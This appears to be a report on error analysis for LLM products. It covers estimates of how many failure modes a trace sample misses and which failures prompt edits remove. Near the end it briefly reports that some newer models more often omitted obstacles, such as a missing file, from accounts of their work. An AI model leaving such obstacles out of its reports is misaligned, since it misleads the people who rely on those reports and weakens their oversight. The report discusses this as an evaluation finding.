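*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for how fast the count of failure modes rises as a team reads more. It first separates four levels that people often mix up, shown here with an example from the leasing assistant.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure event | A tenant asks for a tour tomorrow and gets one today |
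| Category | "Gets bookings wrong" |
| Latent mode | The model doesn't know today's date |
| Intervention | Put the date in the prompt |

All the numbers in this section so far are counts of categories. These categories approximate latent modes, the underlying patterns that nobody can observe directly.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite list could cover every possible use of language models, because new kinds of failure can always appear. They assume that the list is finite, or close to it, for a deployment whose tasks, users, tools, data and policies stay fixed. This is a reasonable description of one product over a few months. For such a deployment they postulate:

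modes seen after T failures ≤ A + σ ln T

Here A and σ are constants for the deployment, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number of modes also can't exceed the total the deployment can produce. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the number of failures raises the limit by the same amount, which is about 1.3 modes when σ is 1.85, the value Arbuzov and colleagues use for planning.

Turning the formula round gives the number of failures a team needs before it could have seen q modes:

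T ≥ exp((q − A) / σ)

Adding five to q multiplies the right-hand side by exp(5/1.85), or about 15, and adding ten multiplies it by about 220. The leasing assistant's 40 errors fell into five categories, so on this estimate a list of ten would take about 600 errors. At the same failure rate, finding that many would mean reading about 1,500 conversations.

The factor of 15 holds only if the number of failure modes follows the postulate's upper bound. A product could instead stay far below that bound for a while and then show several new failure modes at once. Arbuzov and colleagues state this condition explicitly.

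A bigger problem is that they set A to zero and calculated σ from only the final size of each published taxonomy. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories, and they assume it covers about 10,000 failures, which gives 17 / ln 10,000, or 1.85. (The actual count of 7,049 failures would give 1.92.) The same calculation on AutoTraceGT's three lists, with 100, 50 and 50 failed traces and one failure per trace, gives values from 3.3 to 4.3. Finding five more modes would then require only about three to five times as many failures. Even with 500 traces per benchmark, the factor would be between about 5 and 11. With only one point per taxonomy, we can't tell whether a product has many kinds of failure or the analyst likes fine distinctions.

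The main alternative to the logarithm is a power law, in which the number of modes grows as K × T^b, with b between 0 and 1. The number of different words in a growing collection of text roughly follows such a law. Arbuzov and colleagues make a crude estimate that b would be between 0.24 and 0.32 for failure modes. Going from 5 modes to 10 would then take about 9 to 18 times as many failures, which is close to the logarithmic estimate, but going from 17 to 22 would take only two to three times as many. The choice of formula therefore matters mainly to a team that already has a long list and is deciding whether to keep reading.

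The paper acknowledges that σ wasn't fitted to a discovery curve, which would show how the number of modes rises as someone reads more failures from one deployment. Its authors knew of no such curve for any taxonomy of LLM errors. Their three sources for σ cover general, coding and mathematical benchmarks, and they warn that modes may accumulate faster in agents and long conversations. Lu and colleagues have since plotted the number of categories their program finds as it reads more, and the curve levels off. But they rescaled runs of different lengths to a common axis, and the program stops once new categories become rare, so the plot doesn't show which formula is right. A team can draw the curve for its own product by recording how many modes it has found after every 20 traces.

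Arbuzov and colleagues have better support for their claim that failures concentrate in a few categories. They estimate that the top five of 17 categories account for about 57% of failures and the top ten for about 81%. The prevalences in ErrorAtlas add up to 54% and 84%. Their example from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, is less convincing. Two Python error types account for 86% of failures across 14 models, but the larger one, AssertionError (64%), only means that a test found a wrong result, which doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made.

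### From categories to evaluators

A failure category can be common and still make a poor evaluator. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to a different set of agents and compares failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition occurred in 71% of failed traces but also in 59% of successful ones, so an evaluator that failed every trace with a repeated step would reject most successful traces. Incorrect verification, where an agent checks a result and gets the check wrong, was much more useful because it occurred in 66% of failed traces and only 14% of successful ones.

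Other categories are too vague for a judge to apply reliably. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, reports that judge models given identical inputs and definitions can disagree about which kind of failure occurred. People also disagreed when using the first version of MAST, and only rewriting the definitions fixed this.

One category may also need several evaluators, or none. For "edit application errors", a team would probably want code that checks the syntax and a separate check for whether the agent changed the right file. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that one intervention can also address several categories. A Python interpreter, for example, helps with arithmetic, unit conversion and counting. Constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to follow a required format, makes some formatting failures impossible, so they don't need an evaluator.

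They suggest that about 50 interventions cover most failures in many domains, but say this is a rule of thumb and isn't derived from their model. The figure seems high given their own evidence, since the taxonomies they cite mostly have 8 to 20 categories and they expect one intervention to cover several. It counts ways of preventing failures, so it doesn't contradict Shankar's figure of four to seven judges.

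The published lists don't contradict her range either. If a product has 10 to 20 failure modes, four to seven judges would be enough if between 20% and 70% of the modes need one. That's a wide range, and none of these taxonomies measured the share. The 10 to 20 figure is also uncertain for a product like the leasing assistant, because benchmarks mostly score whether an agent completed a task or gave the right answer and could easily miss a failure like its missed handoff.

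## Estimating how many failure modes a sample missed

A list of failure modes can only include failures that appeared in the traces someone read. A team can use probability and its own counts to roughly estimate how much it missed.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a failure mode has prevalence p, meaning that it occurs in a share p of all traces. One random trace misses it with probability 1 − p, so n random traces all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. This gives:

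chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Prevalence | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.5% | 99.4% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 26.0% | 63.4% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 2,995 |

The usual sample of 100 traces is plenty for catching a failure that affects one conversation in twenty, but it has more than a one-in-three chance of missing one that affects one in a hundred. A product may have several of these rarer failures. If ten independent failure modes each occur in 1% of traces, a sample of 100 will include about six of them on average, and the chance of finding all ten is about 1%.

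These figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes the reviewer records the failure whenever it occurs. A reviewer who notes only the first problem in each trace will miss some failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of traces and the reviewer records it half the time, the chance of finding it in 100 traces drops from 63% to 39%.

Reviewing more traces over time can catch failures that were absent from the first 100. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 fresh traces per cycle, typically every two to four weeks. A team that reads 100 a month for a year has a 70% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.1% of traces, and is very unlikely to miss one that occurs in 1%. These estimates assume that each failure stays equally common all year, which a new model or prompt could easily change.

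### Twenty traces with nothing new

In an earlier version of the FAQ entry *Why is “error analysis” so important in LLM evals*, Husain suggested reading at least 100 traces and stopping once about 20 in a row had produced no new category. Husain and Shankar have since dropped the 20-trace figure, but Kortix's instructions for agents still include it.

Twenty traces with no new failure mode are weak evidence that none remain. At 95% confidence, up to about 14% of traces could still contain one. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 for p.

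A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same result. If something hasn't happened in n random trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is 15% for 20 traces and 3% for 100. A 1% limit requires 300 traces in a row with no new failure mode.

The 14% is an upper bound, and the true share is probably lower. But if one in twenty traces still showed a new failure mode, a reviewer would see 20 in a row without one 36% of the time. A reviewer who keeps reading until such a run appears is more likely to be misled, because the run has several chances to occur by luck.

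Software testers have the same difficulty with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to another program. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a fuzzer run on an image library to find new paths through its code. After 12 hours, it had found no new path for 18 minutes, although a better estimate put the expected wait at about a minute and a half. After 24 hours, the latest discovery was only 31 seconds old, but the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. Anyone going by the time since the last discovery would have been more inclined to stop at 12 hours than at 24, even though the next discovery was expected sooner at 12 hours.

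Husain's stated aim was to prioritise the most frequent failures, and he wrote that teams shouldn't try to catch every possible one. Reviewing the first 100 traces is mostly enough for that aim. The 20-trace rule is a reasonable way to decide when to start fixing things, but it can't show that the list of failure modes is complete.

### Estimating from failures seen once

Böhme's better estimate comes from ecology. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest can't catch every species, so they use the rare ones they did catch to estimate how many they missed. If many species turn up exactly once, there are probably others about as rare that didn't turn up. A beetle that turns up hundreds of times gives almost no information about the missing species.

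The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed out of wartime codebreaking, makes this precise:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. A second estimator, Chao1, gives the total number of kinds:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 f₂)

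S is the number of kinds found so far and f₂ is the number that have occurred exactly twice.

In an invented example, a team has coded 60 product failures into 12 modes. Five modes occurred once, two occurred twice, and the other five account for 51 failures. Good–Turing gives a 5/60, or about 8%, chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode. Chao1 gives 12 + (59/60) × 25/4, or about 18 modes in all, so the team may have missed six. Statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound because a sample contains little evidence of very rare modes.

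The 8% is the chance that the next failure reveals a new mode. If the team read 150 traces to find its 60 failures, the chance that the next trace reveals a new mode is 5/150, or about 3%, so the team should expect to read about 30 more traces before finding one.

Böhme also describes a formula for how many kinds further sampling would reveal. With f₀ for the estimated number of missing kinds, m more observations should bring the count to:

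S + f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))^m]

For the invented product, coding another 60 failures should reveal three or four more modes. The team would need to read about 150 more traces to find those failures, and can decide whether the new modes are worth the reading. Ecologists generally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, so the team shouldn't use the formula to plan a year of reviews.

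If the estimate of 18 failure modes is right, the number of judges rises only modestly. In the invented leasing assistant from the start of this report, one failure mode in three needed a judge. At that rate, 12 modes would need four judges and 18 would need six, both within Shankar's range. But the rate could well be different for rare modes.

### How far to trust the estimates

With 60 failures, a single new observation can change the Chao1 estimate substantially. If the sixty-first failure repeats one of the five modes seen only once, the estimate falls from 18 to about 15. If it belongs to a new mode, the estimate rises to about 22.

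Good–Turing is also imprecise at this sample size. Böhme cites a result that its mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 60 failures means a typical error of up to 13 percentage points on an estimate of 8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good–Turing to analyse facts missing from a model's training data, gives a stricter guarantee. At 95% confidence, it allows an error of up to 67 points with 60 failures. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 10,000 failures, more than any product team is likely to code by hand. The guarantee is much more pessimistic than a typical case because it has to hold for any possible distribution.

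The estimate also depends on the formula. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one prompt could have, including meanings that haven't appeared yet. One of its starting points is a simple conversion of Good–Turing, S × n / (n − f₁), which it modifies to address its shortcomings. The simple conversion gives 13 modes for the invented product instead of 18. It works best when all kinds are about equally common, which is rarely true of failure modes.

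The estimates also depend on how the reviewer sorts the notes. A reviewer who files each odd failure under the nearest broad category will have no modes that occurred once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding anything new will be 0%. If the reviewer instead makes a new category for every odd note, the estimate from the same traces will be high.

Both estimators assume the observations are random draws from the same source and the chance of each failure doesn't change much during sampling. A prompt fix halfway through the sample breaks the second assumption. The formulas above also assume each observation belongs to exactly one category. A team that tags every failure in a trace can instead use a version Böhme describes, which counts the traces containing each mode.

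Targeted sampling breaks the assumption of random draws, sometimes badly. Suppose an agent searches the logs for more examples of the five modes seen once, and finds one more of each. No mode now appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate drops to zero and the Chao1 estimate to 12. The list looks complete, although the agent never looked for anything unfamiliar. An agent that picks the strangest traces it can find will push the estimates up instead. A team that lets an agent choose traces therefore needs a separate random batch for these calculations.

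Fuzzers also change what they sample over time, because they build on inputs that triggered new program behavior. Böhme ran one on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimators still became more accurate as inputs accumulated. But the early errors could be large. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, the forecast for five minutes later was that the fuzzer would have covered 72% of the code's statements, but it had covered 83%. Twelve hours in, the Chao1 formula gave a total of about 6,400 paths. After a week the estimate was 5,408, and the fuzzer had found all but 16 of those. So a single Chao1 estimate can be too high, even though the method gives a lower bound on average. These runs had tens or hundreds of millions of inputs, so the results are only mildly encouraging for someone with 60 failures.

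*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) also uses this theory, to estimate how many theorems a language model knows. Neither that paper nor the other two counts failure modes in a product, so there is no direct test of how well the estimators work on this problem. The estimators' advantage over the logarithmic formula of Arbuzov and colleagues is that they need only the team's own counts, not a constant taken from someone else's taxonomy.

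### The "five users" rule in usability testing

Usability researchers have argued for decades about a small number that began as practical advice. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, used a formula from his earlier work with Tom Landauer:

problems found = N × (1 − (1 − L)^n)

N is the total number of usability problems in a design, n is the number of people who test it, and L is the share of problems that one person finds. This is the detection formula with the same prevalence for every problem. L averaged 31% across many projects, so five users should find about 85% of the problems.

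Nielsen argued that a team with money for 15 users should run three rounds of five and fix what it finds between rounds. Repeated error analysis follows the same logic. But Nielsen's 31% rate is very high for an LLM failure mode. If each failure occurred in 1% of traces, a team would need about 190 traces to find 85% of the failure modes.

Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported in 2001 that five users had found only 35% of the problems on one shopping site. Christine Perfetti describes the test in *Eight is Not Enough*. Eighteen people each shopped for CDs of their choice and ran into 247 obstacles, including some serious ones that first appeared with the later users. The team estimated that the site had over 600 problems in total. The 35% must refer to the 247 obstacles found rather than the estimated total, because the later users each kept adding more than five new ones. The first five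 users therefore found about 86 problems, only about 14% of the estimated total.

Perfetti's explanation was that no two shoppers wanted the same thing or shopped the same way. The same is true of chatbot users, so this study is probably a better precedent for LLM products than tests where everyone performs one fixed task.

A particular group of five users may miss many problems, even when groups of five find most of them on average. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

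The deeper fault in the formula is that it treats all problems as equally easy to find. Schmettow (2012), in *Sample Size in Usability Studies*, reanalysed a study in which 17 inspection sessions had found 88 problems, nearly half of them only once. He compared three models of the same data:

| Model | Problems still unseen | Sessions needed to find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All problems equally visible | 8 | 11 |
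| Equally visible, with a Good–Turing adjustment | 20 | 16 |
| Visibility varies between problems | 74 | 56 |

The third model fitted the data best. Schmettow explains that obvious problems turn up repeatedly, which raises the average detection rate without adding new ones to the list, while obscure problems take far longer to find than you would expect from that average.

The same thing can happen with LLM failures. Suppose a product has ten failure modes with an average prevalence of 5%. If every mode is at 5%, 100 traces will almost certainly reveal all ten. If two are at 22% and eight at 0.75%, the average is still 5%, but 100 traces will reveal only about six. The leasing assistant, with 17 of its 40 errors in one category, looks more like the second case.

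Schmettow rejects any fixed number, including 56, and doesn't claim that his own model is definitive. He suggests estimating the share of problems still undiscovered as the study goes on, and stopping when it falls below a target such as 20%. By that standard, the invented team that found 12 of an estimated 18 failure modes should keep reading, since a third are still missing.

The count also starts again when the users or their tasks change, as MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains. It adds that the 85% covers only the more obvious problems, which affect over a third of users. For an LLM product, opening a new channel or adding a tool has much the same effect as changing the tasks.

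### Rare failures that do the most harm

None of these estimates shows whether a missing failure mode matters. *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, a paper from the usability debate, found that Nielsen's formula fitted its data for simple counts of problems but could have been highly misleading once the problems' frequency and severity were considered.

Suppose that in one conversation in a thousand, the leasing assistant tells an applicant that the building doesn't accept families with children, which US housing law mostly forbids. A reviewer who reads 100 random traces has a 9.5% chance of seeing this. At 10,000 conversations a month, it happens about ten times, and each case could bring a legal complaint. A clumsy reply in one conversation in ten would rank higher on a list of failure modes sorted by frequency but do far less damage.

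Finding no such statement in 100 random traces is also weak evidence of safety, because the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 3%, or 300 conversations a month. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how Good–Turing also gives an upper limit for programs in which testing has exposed no error. A dangerous failure that nobody has seen must belong to an undiscovered mode, so it can't be more common than all the undiscovered modes combined. For the invented product, that limit is about 3% of traces, which is too high to be reassuring.

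The team would have to read about 3,000 more random traces to have a 95% chance of finding the statement about families. It would need far fewer if it read only conversations where the failure could occur. Suppose applicants mention children in 5% of conversations, and the assistant gives the unlawful answer in 2% of those. Searching the logs for mentions of children and reading 150 of the matches gives the same 95% chance. If three of the 150 contain the failure, the team can also estimate its overall prevalence as 2% of 5%, or 0.1%.

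A team won't always have such an obvious phrase to search for. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, list several other ways to choose traces, each with a weakness. Clustering similar traces and reading some from each cluster depends on how the software measures similarity. Reading extreme cases, such as the slowest conversations or those with the most tool calls, may turn up traces that are unusual but good. A classifier trained to flag failures favours the kinds it was trained on. Complaints miss failures that users don't report; for example, an applicant who believes the assistant's false statement about families may look elsewhere without complaining.

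If the logs hold too few relevant conversations, the team can write some. Husain and Shankar recommend synthetic data for testing known failures that are rare in real traffic. The team could use a hundred conversations with fictional parents to test whether the assistant ever gives the unlawful answer, but not to estimate how often it does so with real applicants, who may phrase their questions quite differently.

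All of these methods need some idea of where to look. Somebody had to think of housing law before searching for mentions of children, and a lawyer or an experienced property manager is more likely to think of it than the engineer who built the assistant. Reading random traces is slow, but it can reveal dangers that nobody has imagined, and Husain and Shankar advise keeping some in every batch.

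## Which failures a prompt change removes

Shankar says a product needs few judges because many of its failures go away once developers ask for the right behaviour in the prompt. The course she teaches with Husain explains why this fixes only some failures. *How to think about evals* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025) describes the course's opening session, which presented three "gulfs" that developers have to cross. The gulf of comprehension is the difficulty of knowing what users type and how the product responds when nobody can read every log. The gulf of specification is the difference between what developers want and what they write in the prompt. The gulf of generalization remains when the prompt is clear but the model still doesn't do the job reliably, perhaps because the task is too big for one step.

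A specification failure occurs because the prompt never stated the wanted behaviour. Developers can fix it by making the prompt more explicit. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar give short responses, a particular format and step-by-step reasoning as examples of things teams forget to ask for. A generalization failure persists on some inputs even though the prompt states the behaviour clearly. For this kind, Strick van Linschoten mentions splitting up the task or having the model return structured output.

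The distinction between specification and generalization failures isn't sharp, because a developer can always add detail to a prompt. Suppose the leasing assistant's prompt tells it to hand over to a human when a resident raises something sensitive, but it doesn't hand over when a resident mentions a neighbour's threats. One developer could call this a generalization failure, since threats are plainly sensitive. Another could add "including threats from neighbours" to the prompt and call it a specification failure. A team can patch almost any single case this way. The better test is whether stating the rule in general terms also fixes cases that nobody listed, which a team can only find out by trying.

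### Sorting six failures

A team can sort a failure mode in four steps.

1. Read the exact text the model received in the failing traces, including retrieved documents and tool results. Check whether it states the wanted behaviour, and whether the model had the facts and tools it needed.
2. If the behaviour is missing from the prompt, state it. If a fact or a tool is missing, supply that instead.
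3. Rerun the failing traces, then run fresh cases in which the same failure could occur.
4. Count the failures again. If they persist although the prompt is clear and nothing else is missing, treat the mode as a generalization failure.

The table applies the first two steps to six failures. The recipe and tracking-link examples come from hamel.dev. The others come from the leasing assistant, but their causes are assumed for illustration.

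| Failure | What the team finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe assistant suggests dishes that the user's diet rules out | The prompt doesn't mention dietary restrictions | Prompt |
| The leasing assistant puts web formatting in a text message | The prompt doesn't mention text messages | Prompt, or code that strips the formatting |
| A support agent says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link | The agent has no way to fetch the link | Tool |
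| The leasing assistant books a tour for today when the tenant said tomorrow | The model doesn't know today's date | Data |
| The leasing assistant loses track of a sentence split over several texts | The software sends each text to the model separately | Code that waits and joins the texts |
| The leasing assistant doesn't hand over when a tenant asks for a human | The prompt already tells it to | None that is obvious, so perhaps an evaluator |

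Only the first two rows are specification failures. The next three are neither kind, since no wording can give an agent a tracking link it has no way to fetch. But repairs to tools, data and code also save the team from building judges, so the "share that survive prompt fixes" in the formula for the number of judges should be the share that survive all the easy repairs. Husain and Shankar seem to agree, writing on hamel.dev that many of the issues a team discovers will be straightforward bugs it can fix at once without an evaluator.

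The fix for the date failure adds a line to the prompt, but software has to fill in the right date each day. One team could therefore count it as a prompt fix and another as a data fix.

The last row is worth rechecking before anyone builds a judge. The handoff judge's list may include a situation, such as a request for a same-day tour, that the assistant's own prompt leaves out. Failures in that situation are specification failures until someone copies the rule into that prompt.

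### Checking that the fix worked

Rerunning the failing traces is the quickest test of a new prompt, but it makes almost any change look good because models often give different answers to the same input. Suppose the assistant mishandles a certain kind of request 40% of the time, roughly at random. If the team collects ten failed traces and reruns them with the old prompt, about six will pass. A team that had rewritten the prompt would probably credit the rewrite. Running the old and new prompts several times each on the same inputs avoids this mistake.

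Fresh cases are also necessary because a developer who writes an instruction while looking at ten failures may produce one that fits little beyond those ten. Enough of the fresh cases must be ones where the failure could occur. Fifty random conversations are a poor test of a fix for date errors if only four mention a date.

By the rule of three, if a new prompt produces no failures in 50 fresh cases, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. With no failures in 300 cases, it could still be about 1%. How much this uncertainty matters depends on how common the failure was before the change. The table shows the chance of seeing no failures if the new prompt had no effect.

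| Failure rate before the change | No failures in 50 cases | No failures in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 7.7% | almost 0% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 61% | 4.9% |

Fifty test cases without a failure are strong evidence that a prompt change has reduced a failure that used to occur 10% of the time, but very weak evidence if the failure occurred only 1% of the time. Teams can confirm most fixes to common failures in an afternoon. They will rarely confirm fixes to uncommon ones, and may mark those failures as fixed anyway. Some failures that seem to disappear after a prompt change have presumably just not recurred yet.

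### Adding what the prompt left out

The best controlled evidence on specification failures comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A language model proposed the requirements, partly from real prompts and partly from mistakes in sample outputs, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three human annotators found important. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements and measured how often the outputs met all 20. Python scripts checked some requirements and LLM judges checked the rest, agreeing with human labels 95.6% of the time.

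Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but in only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather where it matters.

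A conditional rule applies only in some conversations, so a random sample usually contains fewer violations of it than of a rule about format. A reviewer of 100 traces is therefore most likely to miss violations of conditional rules, which are also the rules that models are worst at inferring when the prompt omits them. Most of the leasing assistant's handoff rules are conditional.

Developers also don't seem to be good at guessing which requirements they need to state. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements taken from existing prompts, the models still met 65.2% of them. This suggests that many prompts give detail where the model doesn't need it, though those instructions may still be worth keeping in case the model changes.

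When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. This strongly supports Shankar's point, because it means one clear sentence is usually enough. But when the prompt stated 19 requirements, GPT-4o's average dropped to 85.0%.

Stating a requirement in the prompt probably removed well over half of its violations. This is a rough estimate from the figures above, and it assumes that the 22.6% is in percentage points and that accuracy on stated requirements in the ten-requirement prompts was between 85.0% and 98.7%. At 85.0% accuracy, violations fall from 37.6% of outputs to 15%, a reduction of 60%. At 98.7%, they fall from 23.9% to 1.3%, a reduction of 95%.

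Cutting violations by over half doesn't remove over half of the failure modes, because a requirement whose violation rate falls from 38% to 15% is much improved but still on the team's list. The study also covered single tasks with 60 requirements chosen for the experiment, and its models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are old. Current models very likely follow stated requirements better. They may also meet more of the unstated ones, as o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the three, did in the study. If so, fewer specification failures will turn up in traces, and prompt edits will remove a smaller share of what a team finds, even though the product is better.

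### Repairs with a before and after

Husain's best-known example of a repair is the leasing assistant's trouble with dates. He reports in his field guide that its success rate on requests such as "two weeks from now" rose from 33% to 95%. The team read conversation logs, sorted the date failures into types, built tests for them and measured progress, but Husain doesn't say what the repair was. Putting today's date in the prompt is an obvious candidate, but code is also suited to calculating the date two weeks from now.

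Cemri and colleagues, whose taxonomy of multi-agent failures has 14 modes, tried prompt changes and structural changes and reported them separately. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation. Their structural change sends work back through the agents until the one playing the technology officer confirms that it has passed every review. For AG2, a framework in which agents solve problems by talking to each other, they gave the prompt a clearer structure and a section on verifying the answer.

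| System and task | Change | Failures before | Failures after | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing assistant, dates | Not named | 67% | 5% | 93% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths problems | Prompt | 16% | 11% | 30% |
| ChatDev, software tasks | Role prompts | 75% | 66% | 13% |
| ChatDev, software tasks | Structure | 75% | 59% | 21% |

The ChatDev percentages correspond to 8 successes out of 32 tasks at the start, 11 with the new role prompts and 13 with the new structure. Differences of two or three tasks could easily be luck, but most of the failures remained. Cemri and colleagues conclude that simple fixes aren't enough and that reliable multi-agent systems will need deeper design changes.

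The leasing assistant and ChatDev results differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. The date figure tracks a single failure mode that the team had already identified and was trying to fix. The ChatDev figure covers whole tasks, and a program can fail for many reasons, so removing one failure mode may only expose the next. Shankar's claim is about failure modes, so the leasing assistant is the closer comparison. But Husain picked it as a success story for a guide, and 5% of date requests still failed.

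The team also built tests for dates as part of the repair, so it still needed an evaluator after this fix. Code can check whether a date is correct, so the evaluator probably didn't need to be an LLM judge.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the same finding from the models' system card, where the comparison is with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

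It's hard to say whether this is a model failure or a specification failure. Most people would expect a worker to mention a missing file without being told to, so the omission looks like a fault in the model. But an instruction helped a lot, as it would with a specification failure. The improvement was described as substantial, not complete, so some of the problem appears to have remained even with a clear instruction. A team building on these models would have good reason both to add such an instruction and to keep checking for the failure.

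The episode also fits another result from Yang and colleagues, who compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. When a prompt left a requirement out, 5.9% of the comparisons showed a drop of more than 20% after a model update, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. So a behaviour that one model produces without being told to can become a specification failure with the next, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

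### What prompt optimizers recover

A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. It is another way to estimate how many failures come from the prompt's wording, since it can try far more versions than a person would.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises prompts roughly as a developer does after reading traces. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of examples and collects the traces, scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. A language model uses these to work out what went wrong and propose a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. It then picks another prompt from the pool to improve, favouring those that do best on many individual examples. This lets GEPA build on a prompt that helps with a few hard cases even if its average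 score is mediocre.

The optimizer GEPA improved scores by 13% in aggregate with two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B, while an earlier optimizer, MIPROv2, improved them by 5.6%. The tasks included maths, following instructions and answering questions that take more than one search.

One of the starting prompts shows where some of this gain came from. For the second search in a two-step question, the model was told only to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA added instructions to look for documents the first search missed and not just reword the question. It also added an example in which the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region. The starting prompt included none of this, so GEPA was repairing a specification failure, and a rather extreme one. A product team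 that has worked on its prompt for months would probably see a smaller gain.

Yang and colleagues started from fuller prompts, each with 19 requirements, and had less success with ready-made optimizers. An OpenAI optimizer and another called COPRO improved two tasks by 2.8% on average but made the travel adviser 1.1% worse. The researchers then gave COPRO the results of a separate check for every requirement. With Llama 3.3, violations fell from 24.6% to 15.8% for code explanations and from 16.5% to 8.7% for product descriptions, but only from 19.7% to 18.9% for travel advice. Better wording and organisation therefore removed between 4% and 47% of the violations that remained when the prompt already stated nearly every requirement.

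These estimates are probably low for current models, and COPRO could try only nine prompts. Still, they suggest that most failures that remain with a complete prompt are hard to remove by rewriting it, at least with a modest search. This is what we would expect if they are generalization failures.

Optimizers are hard to reconcile with the argument for a small number of evaluators, because they need a score to optimize. COPRO became dependable only when it had a check for each of the 20 requirements in a task. A team that wants an optimizer to remove its failures has to build evaluators for them first, which is the work that fixing the prompt was supposed to avoid. A developer who adds a missing sentence by hand only needs to read some fresh cases.

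### The missing number

Shankar's claim depends on what share of the failure modes that teams find across many products a prompt edit removes. None of these sources reports that share. Husain and Shankar, who have seen far more products than most people, say that "many" teams discover preferences they never specified. Yang and colleagues measured violations of requirements in an experiment, and Cemri and colleagues measured completed tasks, so neither result can substitute for the missing share.

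Prompt edits and other simple repairs wouldn't have to remove a very high share of failure modes for four to seven judges to be enough. Suppose a product has 20 failure modes, which is at the top of the range in most published lists. If five in nine of the modes remaining after the repairs need a judge, as in the invented leasing assistant, the repairs have to remove 37% of the original 20 to get down to seven judges. The evidence on single requirements makes that share believable but doesn't establish it.

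Researchers could measure the share by recruiting ten products of different kinds. Before any repairs, someone who knows each business would do error analysis on random traces, and the researchers would finalize the list of failure modes and the criteria for including one. Each product's own developers would then get a set time, perhaps two hours per mode, to change only the prompt. The researchers would log repairs to tools, data and code separately.

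Testing each edit would mean running the old and new prompts on 60 fresh cases where the failure could occur, with graders who didn't know which prompt had produced each output. If the new prompt produced no failures in 60 cases, the remaining failure rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence. Testing 12 failure modes in each of ten products would produce 14,400 outputs, which would take 240 hours to grade at a minute each. If prompt changes removed around 60% of the 120 failure modes, the margin of error on that share would be about nine percentage points, and somewhat more because failures in the same product tend to have related causes.

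The study should publish failure counts for each mode as well as a yes or no, because a failure that still occurs 1% of the time has a 55% chance of not appearing in 60 cases. It should also record how old each prompt is. A prompt change could remove 80% of failure modes for a team that wrote its prompt last week, but 20% for a team that has revised its prompt for a year and already made the easy repairs.

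## How prompt fixes fail or cause new failures

Fixing a prompt usually means adding an instruction, which the model must follow along with all the others. On Lenny's Podcast, Husain said that developers without evals change a prompt and hope they haven't broken anything else. Yang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to worry, since GPT-4o followed requirements less reliably when the prompt stated 19 of them. GPT-4o is an old model, but 19 requirements is a short list for a product.

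### How many instructions are too many

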